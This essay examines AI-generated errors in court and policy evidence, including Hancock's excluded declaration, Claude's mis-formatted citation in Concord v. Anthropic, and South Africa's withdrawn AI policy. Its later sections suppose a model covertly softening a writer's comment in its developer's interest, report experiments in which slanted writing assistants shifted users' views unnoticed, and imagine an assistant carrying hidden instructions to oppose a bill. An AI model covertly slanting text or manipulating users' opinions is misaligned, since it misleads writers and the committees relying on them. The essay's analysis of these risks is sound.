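Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on 10 January 2025. She explains in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion* that courts apply the rules on expert evidence less strictly at such an early stage, so she considered each expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility. She accepted that Hancock was qualified, that he hadn't meant to cite fake sources and that his explanation was plausible.

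The judge excluded Hancock's declaration anyway, because he had signed it under penalty of perjury. She reasoned that a court has to be able to trust such a document, and that false statements break that trust even if they are innocent and the expert's conclusions are correct. She was particularly troubled that Hancock normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but hadn't done so for a court. Once she had excluded his expert testimony, she had no reason to consider the corrected version.

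Provinzino objected to experts giving up their own judgment in favour of ready-made AI answers. She did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research or for failing to disclose it. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. An expert who answered honestly would disclose her AI use to the lawyer who hired her, but not necessarily to the court.

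The exclusion doesn't seem to have hurt Minnesota's case much. Provinzino admitted the other academic's declaration. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court later upheld the denial of an injunction because Franson had waited 16 months to ask for one.

### A wrong title in Anthropic's evidence

Four months after that ruling, a smaller mistake appeared in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers accuse the AI company Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how large a sample of users' exchanges with its model, Claude, Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's expert, Ms. Chen, cited a statistics article in her declaration. At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' lawyers told the judge that the article didn't exist and that its supposed authors had never worked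 together.

The mistake came from Claude and Anthropic's outside lawyers, not from Chen. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025), one of those lawyers, swore that she had given Claude a link to a real article and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude's citation had the right link, journal and year but the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers who checked it by hand missed the errors. Chen had read the real article, which supported her.

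In her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She thought it less serious than Hancock's case because the article was real and a person had found it. She struck out one paragraph of the declaration, but added that the error undermined the credibility of the rest, which she took into account when deciding about the sample.

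The disputed exchanges were rare, at an expected 6 in every 100,000. To estimate so small a share with 95% confidence and a relative margin of error *e*, a statistician needs roughly

n = 1.96² / (0.00006 × e²)

exchanges. Anthropic wanted a margin of 25%, which requires about 1 million. The publishers wanted 5%, which requires about 26 million. Van Keulen chose 11.3% and ordered 5 million. Both experts had accepted that anything from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid, so she settled near the strict end of that range. Her order doesn't show how much the wrong title contributed.

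### How courts learn about AI help

NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a case in Tacoma, Washington. In August 2026, the judge excluded the plaintiff's expert because his report cited academic articles that didn't exist. Without him, the plaintiff had too little evidence to continue, and the judge dismissed the claims without a trial. The plaintiff's lawyer had earlier conceded that she helped prepare expert reports in the case, and that the false citations came from two AI tools she didn't understand how to use. The experts apparently hadn't checked the citations.

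In both *Concord* and *LeDoux*, a lawyer's use of AI put errors into an expert's evidence. If a judge had asked Chen whether she had used AI to write her declaration, her truthful answer would presumably have been no. A disclosure rule for expert reports therefore has to cover everyone who worked on the text.

False references have exposed some AI use, but the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) and *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describe several cases in which experts revealed it under questioning.

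| Case | What AI did | How this came out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Celsius* (2023) | Wrote a 172-page report within 72 hours | The expert's testimony | Report excluded |
| *Weber* (2024) | Checked a damages calculation | The expert's testimony | Calculation rejected |
| *Kohls* (January 2025) | Expanded notes into paragraphs | False references | Declaration excluded |
| *Ferlito* (April 2025) | Confirmed an opinion the expert had already written | The expert's own account | Expert allowed |
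| *Concord* (May 2025) | Formatted references | Wrong title and authors | One paragraph struck out |
| *Khoury* (2025) | Helped draft a report | Questioning before trial | Case dismissed before a ruling on the expert |
| *LeDoux* (2026) | Supplied references | False references | Expert excluded and case lost |

*Ferlito* is the only case in the table in which nobody found that AI had introduced a fault into the evidence. The expert, who had decades of practical experience, wrote his report and then asked ChatGPT about the best way to fix a hammer head to its handle. He said he was "quite amazed" that the answer matched his own. The judge saw no problem because the expert hadn't relied on ChatGPT.

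The *Weber* expert, by contrast, couldn't remember his prompt or explain how Microsoft's Copilot had reached its answer. The judge tried Copilot on the same problem and got three different figures, none of which matched the expert's.

These cases can't show how often experts use AI, because each came to light through an error or an expert's admission. If a model drafts an accurate report and nobody asks the expert whether she used AI, the court record will look as if she had written every word. Many cases settle before anyone questions the experts. As models invent fewer references, questioning will matter more for detecting AI use.

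The *Drug and Device Law Blog* argues that judges who concentrate on false references are missing the larger problem of experts repeating a model's opinions. Courts don't let an expert simply repeat another expert's opinion, and the blog argues that the same rule should apply to a model's. In *Celsius*, for example, the man who signed the report hadn't reviewed the sources it cited, and he estimated that a person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it. Even if the report hadn't contained numerous errors, the court would have had no expert to question about most of it.

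The argument is less convincing for Hancock. He knew the field, had written the bullet points and could defend the opinions in court. If judges excluded every expert who had a model write up her notes, they would lose evidence that cross-examination could have tested. A better test would be whether the expert can explain and defend each step without the model, but judges can apply it only if they know a model was used.

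### South Africa's draft AI policy

A government can also cite sources that don't exist, and its readers can't cross-examine it. South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The news outlet News24 then found that some of the academic sources were fictitious, according to ITWeb. At least six of the 67 references were to works that don't exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more.

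The department responsible at first said that the errors didn't affect the policy's substance, African Insider reports. Hancock had defended his declaration in the same way. But the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

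Malatsi was probably right. Provinzino could set aside one witness and hear another, but readers of a draft policy have no other version to use. Anyone preparing a comment would have had to work out which proposals rested on real research. The comment period had already run for 16 days, and people who had begun writing had wasted some effort.

Nobody has shown publicly how the fake references got into South Africa's draft AI policy. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying that the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. This doesn't establish whether a model only filled in the bibliography or also proposed some of the policy. A record of how the draft was written could have shown which. Whether a model proposed policy matters more than the fake references,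 because the draft was meant to set national rules for AI.

Cabinet had also approved the draft for public comment, so several layers of review missed the problem. Whitehead (2026) quotes Malatsi's explanation in its headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Looking up the 67 references would have taken a few hours and saved the government most of a year. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (Van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a new draft is due before Cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that.

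### What experts and witnesses have to disclose

Many US judges have issued standing orders on AI, according to Dyer and colleagues. Some only remind lawyers to verify what they file, some require disclosure of AI use in any pleading or exhibit, and a few, including some in Ohio, ban AI altogether. An expert who uses a model to polish her prose could comply with one judge's order and break another's.

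The *Weber* judge went further than most judges. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reads the ruling as requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in expert materials. The court should also hold a hearing before admitting AI-generated evidence, to determine whether experts in the field generally accept the method. But *Weber* came from a county court that handles wills and estates, and other courts needn't follow it. The ruling also concerns AI-generated evidence, which may not include a report that AI only polished.

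Some courts abroad are stricter. Under a practice note that took effect in February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, bars experts from using generative AI to draft any part of a report without the court's permission.

The general US federal rules don't mention AI. They require an expert hired for a case to report her opinions, the facts and data she considered, and her pay. If a chatbot supplied some of those facts, she arguably has to include them, but she doesn't have to reveal who worded the report. The same rules usually protect her drafts from the other side. Her prompts may have some protection too. In *Concord*, van Keulen refused to make the publishers hand over prompts they used to investigate Claude but didn't rely on, because prompts can reveal lawyers' thinking. She might have ruled differently on an expert's drafting prompts, such as Hancock's.

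Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require anyone offering machine-generated evidence to show that it meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule had not taken effect when Greenberg Traurig described it in December 2025. Even if the judiciary adopts it, it will do little about AI-assisted experts, because it covers machine output offered without an expert witness. It would apply to a program's damages estimate presented directly to a jury, but if an expert signed a report containing the same estimate, the estimate would fall under the existing Rule 702, which concerns the expert's facts and methods.

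Legislatures' rules for witnesses tend to focus more on money and honesty than on how evidence was written. Before testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives, witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and contracts, and related payments from foreign governments, but not whether AI helped with their written statements. In the UK and Australia, deliberately misleading a parliamentary committee can be a contempt of parliament, even if another person or an AI drafted the evidence. Most people who send written evidence to a committee never appear before it, so nobody questions them about how they wrote their evidence.

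### When the model's developer has a stake

Suppose an agency is deciding whether AI developers must report failures of their systems. The hospital manager writes that the agency "should require" these reports, and a model polishing her comment changes this to "should encourage". If she misses the change, the agency gets a milder comment, and the company that made the model may benefit.

This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. A model could pick up its developer's outlook from its training, or learn to soften firm demands of every kind. It could also lean towards stricter rules, which may sometimes benefit companies with large legal departments. The concern is that the developer has an interest in the outcome and some influence over the text, and the reader doesn't know about either.

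The two court cases about AI provide little evidence of such a slant. Minnesota's law restricts people who spread deepfakes, so OpenAI had at most an indirect interest in the case, and Hancock used its model in defending the law. Claude did help prepare evidence for its own developer, but only by formatting references, and the mistake hurt Anthropic.

Experiments show that a slanted model can influence the people who write with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, set up to argue for one side, that suggested text as they typed. Independent judges rated the posts as more favourable to social media when the assistant favoured it and less favourable when the assistant opposed it. The writers'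 own opinions, measured in a survey afterwards, shifted in the same direction.

In later experiments with 2,582 participants, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect.

This is a problem for the view that signing a text is enough. If a model has changed what the hospital manager thinks without her noticing, she can check every sentence and sincerely agree with it, but she can't declare the influence.

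However, the researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant, and ordinary products may have a much weaker one. The participants were members of the public writing about general questions, and an expert who has studied deepfakes for years should be harder to sway. Neither set of experiments involved evidence about AI regulation or a model whose developer would gain from the shift.

Even a small slant could matter if many witnesses use the same model, because a shared slant wouldn't cancel out as individual mistakes might. Suppose 50 organisations send a committee evidence on an AI bill, and 30 of them drafted it with one company's model. If that model usually suggests voluntary standards, the committee may think 30 organisations reached the same idea independently.

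To measure this directly, researchers could write notes for and against a range of AI rules, have models from several developers expand them, and ask judges who don't know which model wrote each text to rate how strongly it supports the rule. The range should include rules that would burden one developer much more than its rivals, such as a limit on releasing model weights, which would hardly affect a company that never releases them. If a developer's model wrote weaker support than its competitors' models only for the rules that hurt that developer, self-interest would be a better explanation than a general dislike of regulation.

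### Should writers name the model?

Such a test would be more useful to a committee that knew which models its witnesses had used. Naming the model takes a few words, and several publishers already ask authors to do it. If witnesses named the model instead of only saying that AI helped, readers could look up its known slants, put the same question to it, or notice that 30 submissions had used it.

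Naming the model could also mislead readers. A legislator who dislikes a company might dismiss sound evidence because its author had used that company's model to correct her spelling. Readers also cannot tell from the name how much the model contributed, so the author would have to add that it had only polished her draft.

It seems reasonable to ask expert witnesses, and organisations that submit evidence on AI rules, to name any model they used to draft text or suggest arguments. They usually have the time and staff to keep track of this use, and their evidence may have more influence than an ordinary comment. The case for asking every member of the public is weaker, because another question on the form could discourage some people from commenting.

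Witnesses should also say who provided the tool, if it wasn't an ordinary chatbot. A trade association could give its members a writing assistant built on a neutral model, with hidden instructions to oppose a bill. In the co-writing experiments, the researchers' settings slanted the assistants in much the same way, and naming the underlying model wouldn't have revealed the slant.
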